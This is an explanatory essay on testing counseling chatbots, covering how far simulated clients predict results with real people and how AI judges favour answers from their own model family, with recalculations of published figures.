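In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, which tests how well an AI agent handles customer requests such as returning an order. Software checks whether the agent changed the store's database correctly and gave the customer the necessary information. The researchers kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

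The agent did not get its highest score with a simulated customer from its own model family, which is a reason not to assume that a shared family always inflates results. But the experiment tested only one agent, so it can't rule out that a shared family raises scores. Sonnet 4.5 may be an easier customer for every agent, or its training data may have included the tasks.

With human participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. The figures above are more than 20 points higher, but they come from a different set of tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much simulation inflates success. The human participants worked on 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The researchers had set the levels by running every task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and counting the successes, from none to five. The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks is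 therefore 50 percent by construction, about 5 points higher than the rate with human participants.

That small difference hides larger errors in both directions. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of people. On those where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time, it managed only 39.0 percent with people. Seshadri and colleagues measured this with a calibration error, which averages the gaps without letting them cancel:

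$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\left|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level *i*, *M* is the number of levels, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. For the US participants, the error was 15.1 points.

This figure probably makes the simulation look somewhat worse than it is. An agent that succeeds on a task one time in five will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. Some tasks in the hardest group were therefore easier than they looked, and the agent's success rate on that group would also have been above 0 percent with a new set of simulated customers.

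The errors varied between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The simulated average of 50 percent was almost right for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. A counseling test that reports one average could hide a similar gap, so the check with real people should include people who write in different ways.

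The reasons for failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the simulated failures and 24.5 percent of the failures with people. People misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it more often than simulated users did. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too little time making the agent easier to use.

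Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on 165 retail and airline tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It succeeded more often, up to 77.8 percent of the time, with most of the general-purpose models that played customers. These models gave all the details at once, stayed polite, and quietly tried another approach when the agent made a mistake.

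Simulated customers also gave more favorable feedback. When GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55 percent of the scale and its overall performance higher by 18 percent. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, even though the researchers describe simulated feedback as uniformly more positive. A simulated client might similarly overrate how pleasant a counselor was without overrating how much the counselor helped.

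Three separate groups of people did the same tasks, and the calibration error between them was 8.1 points. This gives a baseline for the simulated customers, since even human results don't predict other human results perfectly. The best simulated customer on this measure was GPT-4o, with an error of 9.6 points, although its style of communication was among the less human-like. Fidelity and predictive validity therefore don't always go together. In a small follow-up on 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more human, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Making Marta more lifelike may be worthwhile, but the developer can't assume that it makes her scores more predictive.

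None of these three studies is a therapy trial. The participants acted out written scenarios, and a conversation about returning a lamp has a correct outcome, unlike one about Marta's promotion. The studies show that results with simulated users can be misleading, but their error figures don't apply to counseling.

### Whether the ranking survives

Simulation has a better record at ranking chatbots, which is mainly what a developer choosing between them needs. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used nine AI assistants for math tutoring or writing documents. GPT-4o then played the users, and a model rated the assistants. The researchers compared these ratings with people's ratings across 27 groups of conversations. One group, for example, might contain an assistant's sessions on problems of the same difficulty. With a basic prompt,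 the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Detailed user profiles raised it to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3 percent of the cost of human testing.

These are good results, but the profiles relied on information that a developer with a new chatbot would not have. The researchers extracted the profiles, including how well each person understood the math, from the same people's conversations with the assistants.

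Scores from simulated clients can also correlate highly with people's judgments over many systems and still rank the good ones poorly. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on conversations that required handling someone's emotions, such as comforting a person who had lost a job or refusing an angry customer a refund. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each played the users and tracked their mood and trust. Separately, 42 people played the same characters, talked to two anonymous models at a time and chose the better one, making 4,416 comparisons in total.

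The rank correlation with people was 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, excluding each simulator's own model. But some of the 15 models were much weaker than the rest, which made them easy to rank last. Among the eight models that Qwen3-Max scored highest, again excluding itself, the correlation calculated from the published rankings is only 0.19. Qwen3-Max ranked Gemini 3 Flash eighth of the 15, while people ranked it second. The researchers suggest that people liked Gemini's habit of putting itself on the user's side, with phrases such as "let's figure this out together."

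*AutoSim* (2026), which simulates users of conversational search, had a similar problem with close competitors. Its ranking of 12 systems agreed fairly well with an official ranking based on relevance assessments (Kendall correlation 0.66). Among the six closest systems, the correlation was 0.33 on the 2023 data and 0.87 on the 2024 data. Simulation can tell a good system from a poor one fairly reliably, but it may misrank two systems whose scores are as close as 4.1 and 3.9.

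### The closest test in counseling

One counseling study comes close to answering this question directly. *Reframe Your Life Story* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems with both simulated clients and people. The systems practiced narrative therapy, which helps people retell their life story so that the problem no longer defines them. Seven were general-purpose models with a prompt. The eighth was the researchers' own system, INT, which runs on GPT-4o, plans which stage of therapy to work on and consults examples of expert replies.

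For the simulated test, GPT-4o played 260 clients based on people in a collection of emotional-support chats, then rated each session on four aspects of the therapy. For the human test, 20 people per system discussed their own problems with it for at least half an hour and rated the same four aspects. The researchers also measured "innovative moments," statements in which a client breaks away from the old story, as a share of the words in the session. GPT-4o identified these in the simulated sessions, and two trained researchers did so in ten human sessions per system.

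| System | Rating, simulated clients | Rating, people | Innovative moments, simulated clients | Innovative moments, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT | 3.71 | 3.25 | 35% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.57 | 2.59 | 36% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 2.72 | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3.26 | 2.35 | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-4-plus | 3.23 | 2.52 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.13 | 2.70 | 23% | 22% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 3.00 | 2.33 | 42% | 19% |
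| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.53 | 2.28 | 36% | 19% |

The simulated ratings were too high for every system, by an average of 0.6 points out of 5. They predicted the ranking better. INT came first both times, and the rank correlation calculated from these ratings is 0.79, but DeepSeek-V3 fell from second place to fourth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from sixth to third.

For innovative moments, however, the same calculation gives a rank correlation of −0.55. Doubao-1.5-pro produced the most with simulated clients and the fewest with people. Most of the human figures are so close together that their order means little, but the large differences between those systems in simulation clearly disappeared with people. Feng and colleagues suspect that the simulated clients were too compliant, which seems likely, since a client who readily announces a breakthrough raises this measure directly. Developers have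 particular reason to be wary of any score that counts what the simulated client says about its own progress.

Sharing a model family did not obviously inflate the scores here. GPT-4o played the clients and rated the sessions, but when people took over both roles, the scores of the two systems that ran on GPT-4o fell slightly less, on average, than those of the others.

The study can't show why the two sets of results differ, because both the client and the rater were different. Its human ratings are also imprecise. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, a comparison of two groups of 20 people could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more. INT led the next system by 0.53 points, and the other seven systems were all within 0.44 points of one another. Most participants were college students having a single session, and nobody measured whether they felt better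 weeks later.

MIBot, the chatbot for smokers, has been tested with both people and simulated clients, but the tests differed too much for their results to be compared. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested it with 106 human smokers, whose confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points out of 10 a week later. The Evoke-Sim test with simulated clients counted commitments to quit instead, and it ran MIBot on GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-4o.

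### The study that would fill the gap

None of these studies compares several counseling chatbots both on their scores with simulated clients and on whether real people got better. Such a study would need at least six chatbots, including a deliberately weak one and two that are hard to tell apart. Researchers would randomly assign people with mild or moderate depression to the chatbots, and a clinician would monitor the conversations. Participants would complete the PHQ-9 before starting and again several weeks later.

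Each participant would also have a simulated counterpart, built only from an intake questionnaire, because the session transcript would include information that a developer wouldn't have before testing. Models from more than one family should play the clients.

Clinicians and a model judge would then score both the human and the simulated sessions, without knowing which were which. If the judge agreed with clinicians on the simulated sessions but both scored the human ones lower, the problem would probably be the simulated clients. If the judge and clinicians disagreed about the human sessions, the problem would be the scoring.

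The researchers should publish the simulated ranking before they see the human results, and then test the three claims separately. They would compare the average scores, then check whether the simulated ranking matched the ranking by people's improvement on the PHQ-9, and whether the people who did badly were those whose simulated counterparts had done badly.

Such a study would be expensive, because detecting a true difference of 0.2 points between two chatbots' session ratings takes about 250 people per chatbot if the standard deviation is 0.8. That is why nobody has run one for every new version of a chatbot, but many developers could use a single good study to judge how far to trust their simulations.

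### What simulation can do in the meantime

Testing with simulated clients can be useful even if it doesn't predict how much people will improve. If a chatbot gives a simulated client a dangerous reply, the developer has found a real fault and can fix it before anyone is hurt. The ethics board for the behavioral activation chatbot approved testing with simulated users for this reason, as a step before studies with people. Kuhlmeier and colleagues present their findings as a list of things to improve before such studies.

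Simulated clients can expose a chatbot's faults without being perfectly realistic. While developing MIBot, Ali and colleagues tried early versions on simulated smokers and on researchers playing smokers. Clinicians who read the transcripts found that the chatbot wrote too much, made assumptions about how much the client smoked and started planning too early. A test that reveals no faults is much weaker evidence, because a cooperative client may never create the situation in which the chatbot fails.

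Simulation is also better suited to comparing versions of one chatbot than to comparing unrelated ones. If the simulated client and the judge add the same error to both versions' scores, the error cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. In one encouraging example from Feng and colleagues, INT, which is essentially GPT-4o with added planning and expert examples, beat plain GPT-4o by 0.40 points with simulated clients and 0.53 with people. The errors won't cancel if a change raises the score because of a flaw in the simulation, for instance if it makes the counselor pushier and the simulated clients give in too easily.

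Developers who already have human conversations can use them to improve the simulation. *ChatBench* (2025) studies people answering test questions with an AI's help. When GPT-4o played the user, it at first made too few of the mistakes people make. Training it on human conversations raised the correlation between simulated and human results by 22 to 26 points on questions it had not trained on.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many customer-service agents in simulation, repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. A developer of counseling chatbots could do this with the two or three best ones after they pass the safety tests.

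## Judges that favor their own model family, and how to measure it

Suppose the developer's chatbot runs on a GPT model, the rival runs on a Claude model, and a GPT judge scores them 4.1 and 3.9. The developer's chatbot may counsel better. The judge may also be favoring text from its own model family. If the judge and the chatbot are the same model, the judge may be favoring its own writing, which researchers call self-preference.

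Family preference is the more common worry in counseling tests, because the judge is usually a different model from the same family as the counselor. A judge might even favor a counselor whose only link to the judge's family is training on its dialogues, which the next section covers.

### When software knows the right answer

Bias is easiest to tell from good judgment when software can check the answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models write programs and then judge whether each program, including their own, would pass each of a set of tests. The researchers looked only at the tests that a program had failed and counted how often the judge marked them as passed.

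As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38 percent of the tests that its own programs failed, but on average only 1.9 percent of those failed by programs from other model families, a ratio of about 20. The ratio was about 12 for programs by gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, so GPT-5 also favored a model from its own family.

Every one of these tests had failed, so this can't be a correct preference for better work. It could partly reflect difficulty, since a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted the programs into four groups by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio for its own work was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest, where it made no such errors in judging its own work.

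These judges were answering specific yes-or-no questions, the format that seemed safest for scoring Marta's sessions. That format does reduce self-preference, which was significantly worse on a test of instruction-following when judges instead chose the better of two answers. But yes-or-no questions don't make a judge neutral, even when they have objective answers.

Counseling replies can't be checked by running tests, as code can. The closest the study comes is HealthBench, which tests medical chatbots using rubrics written by people. The researchers used the majority vote of five judges from different model families as the standard. With its general leniency subtracted, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 above that standard. Across all the judges, self-preference was stronger on items about communication and emergency referrals, which are central to counseling, but the estimates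 for single topics are very uncertain.

### Why the obvious comparison is wrong

Without a correct answer to check against, a tester has to infer favoritism from the scores. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the most natural way to do this gives the wrong result.

The experiment used four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts and supplied a judge. Every judge compared the answers from every pair of families on every prompt, in both orders. With four judges, six pairs and two orders, that made 48 judgments per prompt, or 9,312 in all.

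No judge evaluated its own text, so any favoritism was toward another model in its family. An answer that won in both orders got 1 point and its opponent got 0. If the judge's choice changed when the order changed, each answer got half a point. The average number of points that judge family *j* gave candidate family *c* is its support, $P(j,c)$.

One test of this bias is whether a judge favors its own family over the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, a gap of 16 percentage points. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501. On this test, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair.

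But Qwen also wrote the best answers of the four and Yi the worst, according to the whole panel. A fair judge would have supported Qwen more than the others too. To separate the two effects, Awuni and colleagues split each judge's support into parts:

$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is how far above or below average family *c* scores across all judges, which serves as a measure of its quality, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support from judge *j* in particular. The equation has no term for strict or lenient judges because every comparison awards exactly one point in total. By definition, the four values of $b_c$ add up to zero, and so do the values of $\gamma_{jc}$ for any one judge or any one candidate.

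The natural comparison takes a judge's support for its own family *f* and subtracts its average support for the other three:

$$P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c)=\frac{4}{3}\left(b_f+\gamma_{ff}\right)$$

The factor of 4/3 appears because the other three families' values must sum to the negative of the value for *f*. The result still contains $b_f$, so it mixes favoritism with quality. A judge can therefore look biased because its family is strong, and its bias can go unnoticed if its family is weak.

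The solution is to keep the candidate the same and change the judge. The same-family lift is the support a family gets from its own judge, minus the average support that the same family gets from the other judges:

$$L_f=P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)=\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

Every term now concerns the same candidate, so $b_f$ cancels. Qwen got 0.620 from its own judge and an average of 0.544 from the other three, a lift of 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. The table gives the lift for each family and shows how quality distorts the natural comparison. Its last three columns are in percentage points.

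| Candidate | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Same-family lift | Effect of quality | Result of the natural comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 | +8.4 | 16.0 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 | +2.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 | −2.6 | 5.8 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 | −8.0 | −0.4 |

Yi's judge favors its own family exactly as much as Qwen's does, although it had looked fair. The natural comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' ability, as estimated from head-to-head results, while the lift had a correlation of −0.24. Correlations across four families would be weak evidence on their own, but the algebra explains why the correlation for the natural comparison is so high.

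Subtracting the lift from a score would overcorrect, because the other judges aren't neutral either. When Llama's judge favors Llama, it necessarily takes points from Qwen and the others, which lowers the 0.544 in Qwen's row. Qwen's lift is 7.6 points, but its judge scored it only 5.7 points above the average of all four judges.

### How far the result can be trusted

The average lift was 6.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Awuni and colleagues also asked people to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Adjusting for their verdicts barely changed the estimate of family preference, which makes it less likely that the judges were just recognizing quality. However, two raters agreed on only 266 of the pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

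The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The average lift was positive in all 72 ways of running the analysis, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out only the Qwen judge reduced the average lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

The judges were also surprisingly unstable. In 55.4 percent of cases, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner. A judge that has a steady preference but applies it unreliably, choosing its favorite with probability *p* each time, changes its verdict with probability

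$$2p(1-p)\leq 0.5$$

Gemma's judge changed its verdict 78.8 percent of the time, far above this limit, so it must often have been choosing by position. Those cases count as draws, which hides any family preference in them. Among pairs with a consistent winner, the lift was 21.1 points, but those pairs are a selected group that comes disproportionately from judges that changed their verdicts less often.

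All four families date from 2024, and the prompts were general requests in English, not counseling sessions. The formula applies to any judges that divide points among candidates this way. The 6.7-point figure describes only these models and prompts, so it can't be assumed to hold for a current judge reading a conversation with Marta.

### Whether familiarity explains it

A judge might favor models from its own family because their text is familiar. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so researchers can measure how much probability a judge assigns to each token in a text. Awuni and colleagues did this for every answer. The judges gave each token a typical probability of about 50 percent in text from their own family, compared with 25 percent in text from other families.

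They then added this measure to a regression that predicts a judge's support from family, quality, style and length. The coefficient for sharing a family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61 percent. Sharing a family raised an answer's odds of getting the judge's support by about 35 percent without the measure and by 12 percent with it.

Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding from this that familiarity causes 61 percent of family preference. Models with similar training may share habits, such as a certain way of laying out advice, that make text both easier for a related model to predict and more likely to score well with it. Predictability would then correlate with the preference without causing it. Predictable text may also be clearer, and a judge is right to reward clarity. In addition, coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a researcher adds another strong predictor,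 even if the new variable isn't part of the causal chain. An experiment could settle the question by making answers more or less predictable to the judge without changing their quality.

Pombal and colleagues found evidence that familiarity doesn't fully explain the bias, at least for self-preference. They compared judges' own work with about equally predictable work by other models. Among the most predictable programs, judges were 1.48 times as likely to be wrongly generous to their own. The ratio was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on instruction-following, so the bias there was slight or absent.

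The researchers also asked each judge to guess whether it had written a text. The ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge recognized as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't recognize. Recognition therefore tracked the bias more closely than predictability did. This is also only a correlation, and it doesn't directly measure how a judge treats other models in its family.

### Current models judging medical answers

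Much newer models show the same tendency when judging medical answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. For each question, every model then ranked all eight answers, which were anonymized and shown in random order.

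The main measure again keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. It is the average rank an answer gets from the seven other judges, minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it:

$$D=\bar{r}_{\text{others}}-r_{\text{own}}$$

A positive value means that the model placed its own answer closer to first than the other models did. All eight models did so, by an average of 1.22 places. The smallest effect was 0.32, for Qwen 3.8 27B, and the largest was 2.94, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published averages imply that Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked them at about 4.7.

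The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because answers that already rank near the top can't rise much further. Claude Opus 5 had an effect of only 0.97, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it could have gained at most about one place. Opus may therefore be as partial to itself as Sol is, despite its smaller effect.

Simpler measures gave quite different results. Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4 percent of its competitors, which was mostly deserved. Qwen 3.5 122B did so only 30.2 percent of the time, which would suggest little self-preference, yet it ranked its weak answers 0.73 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower out of 5, probably because it scores all answers strictly. Comparing judges on the same answer removes differences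 in quality, but scores, unlike ranks, also need to be adjusted for each judge's strictness.

Hiding the models' names made almost no difference. On the same 200 questions, the average effect was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing names from Marta's transcripts is still worthwhile, especially for human raters, but a model judge can respond to the writing itself even without them.

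Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They say this can't separate family preference from self-preference, because the average includes each model's verdict on its own answer. But their figures allow a rough estimate. If models favored only their own answers, the sibling's neutral verdicts would have cut the effect by about half, to around 0.6. Since it was 1.27, siblings must have favored each other's answers by more than one place on average. This suggests that judging a model with a larger or smaller one from the same family gives little protection against bias.

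Another part of the study is closer to a simulated-client test. The eight models played doctors in 200 consultations with a simulated patient, then ranked the transcripts. The patient was played by a Mistral model from outside the four families. Judges favored their own consultations by 0.53 to 0.62 places, about half as much as with single answers. The length of the conversation made no clear difference, but the consultations had at most eight messages, so the result could be different for a session as long as Marta's.

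The study came out before physicians had finished reviewing the answers, so it shows that models disagree about their own work in a consistent direction, but not which models are closer to a doctor's opinion.

### Judges that seem to disfavor themselves

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found a much more mixed pattern. Of the 20 models they tested, eight favored their own answers, nine disfavored them and three were close to neutral.

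The researchers compared only answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores were no more than 0.25 apart. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and the one paired with it, once in each order. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times. From that, they subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

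LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs, 30.7 points above a baseline of 43.4 percent. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3 percent of pairs, 22.9 points below a baseline of 42.2 percent.

Seven of these 20 models picked the better answer less than 80 percent of the time, even when the difference was large. Of the other 13, six favored themselves, four disfavored themselves and three showed little bias, so incompetent judges alone don't explain the mixed result.

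A larger problem is that the method depends on GPT-5 and Gemini being right about which answers are equal. If they penalize short answers less than most models do, and Claude's answers are short, Claude would often reject its own answers, but so would the other judges. The result would then reflect how judges treat short answers, not a bias by Claude against its own. The baseline doesn't remove this problem, because it covers other models' answers. This is a milder form of the quality problem in the natural comparison, since the method compares one judge's verdicts on different answers. Ruling it out would require knowing how often the other judges chose Claude's answers in the same pairs.

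The result is still a good reason not to assume that every model favors itself. But it can't show how a judge treats other models in its family, and Yang and colleagues say they haven't separated the two.

### A therapy evaluation, recalculated

The evidence closest to counseling comes from Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. They tested four models on prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which clients retell a traumatic memory and stay with the distress it causes. Each model replied to 250 moments from simulated sessions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 then scored the replies from 0 to 1 on six qualities.

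Three of the four models under test came from the same family as one of the judges. Suhas and colleagues compared each judge's average score for the model from its own family with its average score for the other three. Opus scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 higher than the others by 0.221, while Gemini Pro scored Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lower by 0.100 and GPT-5.4 scored GPT-OSS-20B lower by 0.147. Because these differences nearly cancel out, the researchers concluded that there was no systematic favoritism.

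This comparison has the same flaw here as when it misled testers about Qwen and Yi. All three judges ranked Sonnet first, so much of Opus's 0.221 must reflect Sonnet's quality. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest average score of the four, so GPT-5.4 would look harsh toward it even if GPT-5.4 were judging fairly.

Comparing judges' scores for the same model doesn't work here either, because some judges are stricter than others. Opus was the strictest overall, giving an average score of 0.668, compared with 0.774 from Gemini Pro and 0.860 from GPT-5.4. It gave Sonnet 0.833, while the other two judges gave it an average of 0.918, but that gap doesn't by itself show that Opus is biased against its relative.

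The published scores are enough to correct for both model quality and judge strictness. A model's lift is its lead over the other three models under its related judge, minus its average lead under the other two judges. Sonnet led by 0.22 under Opus and by 0.18 and 0.09 under the other two judges, so its lift is about 0.09. The table gives all three results, with negative numbers where a model trailed the others.

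| Model under test | Related judge | Lead according to the related judge | Average lead according to the other judges | Same-family lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.22 | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The correction makes all three effects smaller, and their average is still close to zero, at about −0.03. The overall conclusion of Suhas and colleagues therefore still holds, although their comparison couldn't have established it. Individual judges can still be biased when the average is near zero, and differences of 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 could easily change the order of two similar chatbots.

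Sonnet's lift may come partly from the scale. The two more lenient judges scored it above 0.9, which left it little room to score higher. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near the top, Sonnet's lift almost disappears, while the other two lifts remain negative. With one model per family and no confidence intervals for these differences, we can't say much more about their size.

Even a clear lift wouldn't prove that Opus was biased. Opus marked down replies that interrupted the exposure with reassurance or crisis hotlines, which this treatment advises against, while GPT-5.4 tended to reward those replies for warmth. The judges flagged Sonnet only twice for inserting crisis resources, compared with 139 times for Gemini Flash Lite. If Opus applied the treatment's guidance more accurately than the other judges, its extra support for Sonnet was justified. The lift measures a difference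 between judges, and only clinicians' ratings, which this evaluation didn't include, could show which judge was more accurate.

A regression can make the same two corrections at once. The regression in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test unrelated to CARE-Bench and its counseling clients, has one term for each judge's strictness, one for each model's failure rate, and one for whether the judge and the model share a family. Its three judges, from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable when it came from a model in their own family. The same three models judged the therapy replies, where two of the three lifts were negative.

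### What to assume about an unmeasured judge

A judge can favor its family in one kind of test and not in another. Llama 4 Maverick was 1.34 times as likely to overrate its own programs as those of unrelated models, but only 0.71 times as likely on HealthBench. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the ratios were 1.71 and 0.90.

The same estimator can also give opposite signs for similar judges. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used it on feedback to writers, where a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge preferred a smaller Qwen model's feedback 2.78 percentage points less often than judges from other families did. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, a Qwen judge of the same size had a lift of 7.6 points in favor of its own family.

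A tester therefore shouldn't assume the size or direction of a judge's family preference without measuring it. The developer whose chatbot leads by 0.2 with a related judge can't subtract a standard correction, because the preference might have reduced the lead instead of inflating it. The published lifts are also in different units from the CTRS, so a change of 6.7 percentage points in win rate can't be converted into CTRS points.

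A judge from an unrelated family can still be biased. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 27B overrated both Llama models by more than 4 points relative to its usual leniency, about as much as GPT-5 overrated itself.

Measuring the lift requires at least two chatbots and two judges, with each judge scoring both chatbots. The retest with GPT-5 as user and judge covered only the winning chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If GPT-5 had also scored the original conversations of both Sonnet and the runner-up, the change in the gap between their scores would have shown how much of Sonnet's lead depended on the judge.

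## One model family as data writer, client and judge: an audit of a published test

A judge model can favor a counselor model from another family if the counselor was trained on dialogues from the judge's family. CCD-CBT, a counseling system Liu and colleagues published in April 2026, may have benefited from this. Its base model comes from Alibaba, but OpenAI's GPT models wrote its training dialogues, played its test clients and scored its sessions. This overlap could have raised its scores through the training data, the filter or the simulated client, and researchers have tested some of these effects much better than others.

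### How training data can carry a judge's preferences

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favor models trained on the judges' own writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, producing three "students" that differed only in their teacher. They did this with both Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The students answered 1,305 questions from two standard tests, and the teachers judged the answers in pairs.

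The preference leakage score compares how often a student wins when its own teacher judges with how often it wins when the other student's teacher does. For teachers A and B, it is

$$\text{PLS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA}-\bar W_A}{\bar W_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-\bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right)$$

Here $W_{AA}$ is the win rate of A's student when A judges, and $\bar W_A$ is the average of that student's win rates under both judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60 percent of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40 percent of the time when Gemini judges. Each student averages 50 percent and scores 10 points above that average when its own teacher judges, so the measure is 10/50, or 20 percent. Like the same-family lift, it keeps the student fixed and changes the judge.

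| Teachers, who also judged | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the problem is widespread, but all the large effects involve Gemini. The score can't show which of the two judges is biased. If GPT-4o and Llama had identical preferences and only Gemini favored its own student, the results would look much like these. The experiment shows that leakage can be large, but three families are too few to say how common it is.

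The effect also depended on how closely the judge was related to the data writer. The researchers tested this with Mistral models trained on data written by GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between data writer and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
| The data writer learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| The judge is a close relative, such as GPT-4-turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
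| The judge is an older relative, such as GPT-3.5-turbo for GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second row shows a risk for developers who use an open-weight model to write their dialogues. If that model learned from GPT-4o, a GPT-4o judge may still favor the resulting counselor. The low figure in the last row may partly reflect weaker judges, because a judge that chooses more randomly shows less preference of any kind.

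The training method mattered even more. The 23.6 percent came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's text. The score fell to 5.2 percent when the students learned only which of two answers the teacher preferred, and to −2.7 percent when the teacher's answers were only included as examples in the prompt. The researchers also mixed the teacher's answers with other data. The score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

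The students evidently pick up a recognizable style. The judges did no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify the teacher was right 82.4 percent of the time. The researchers then had another model rewrite the answers to remove differences in style while keeping the content. This cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, but the score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8 to 14.6 percent.

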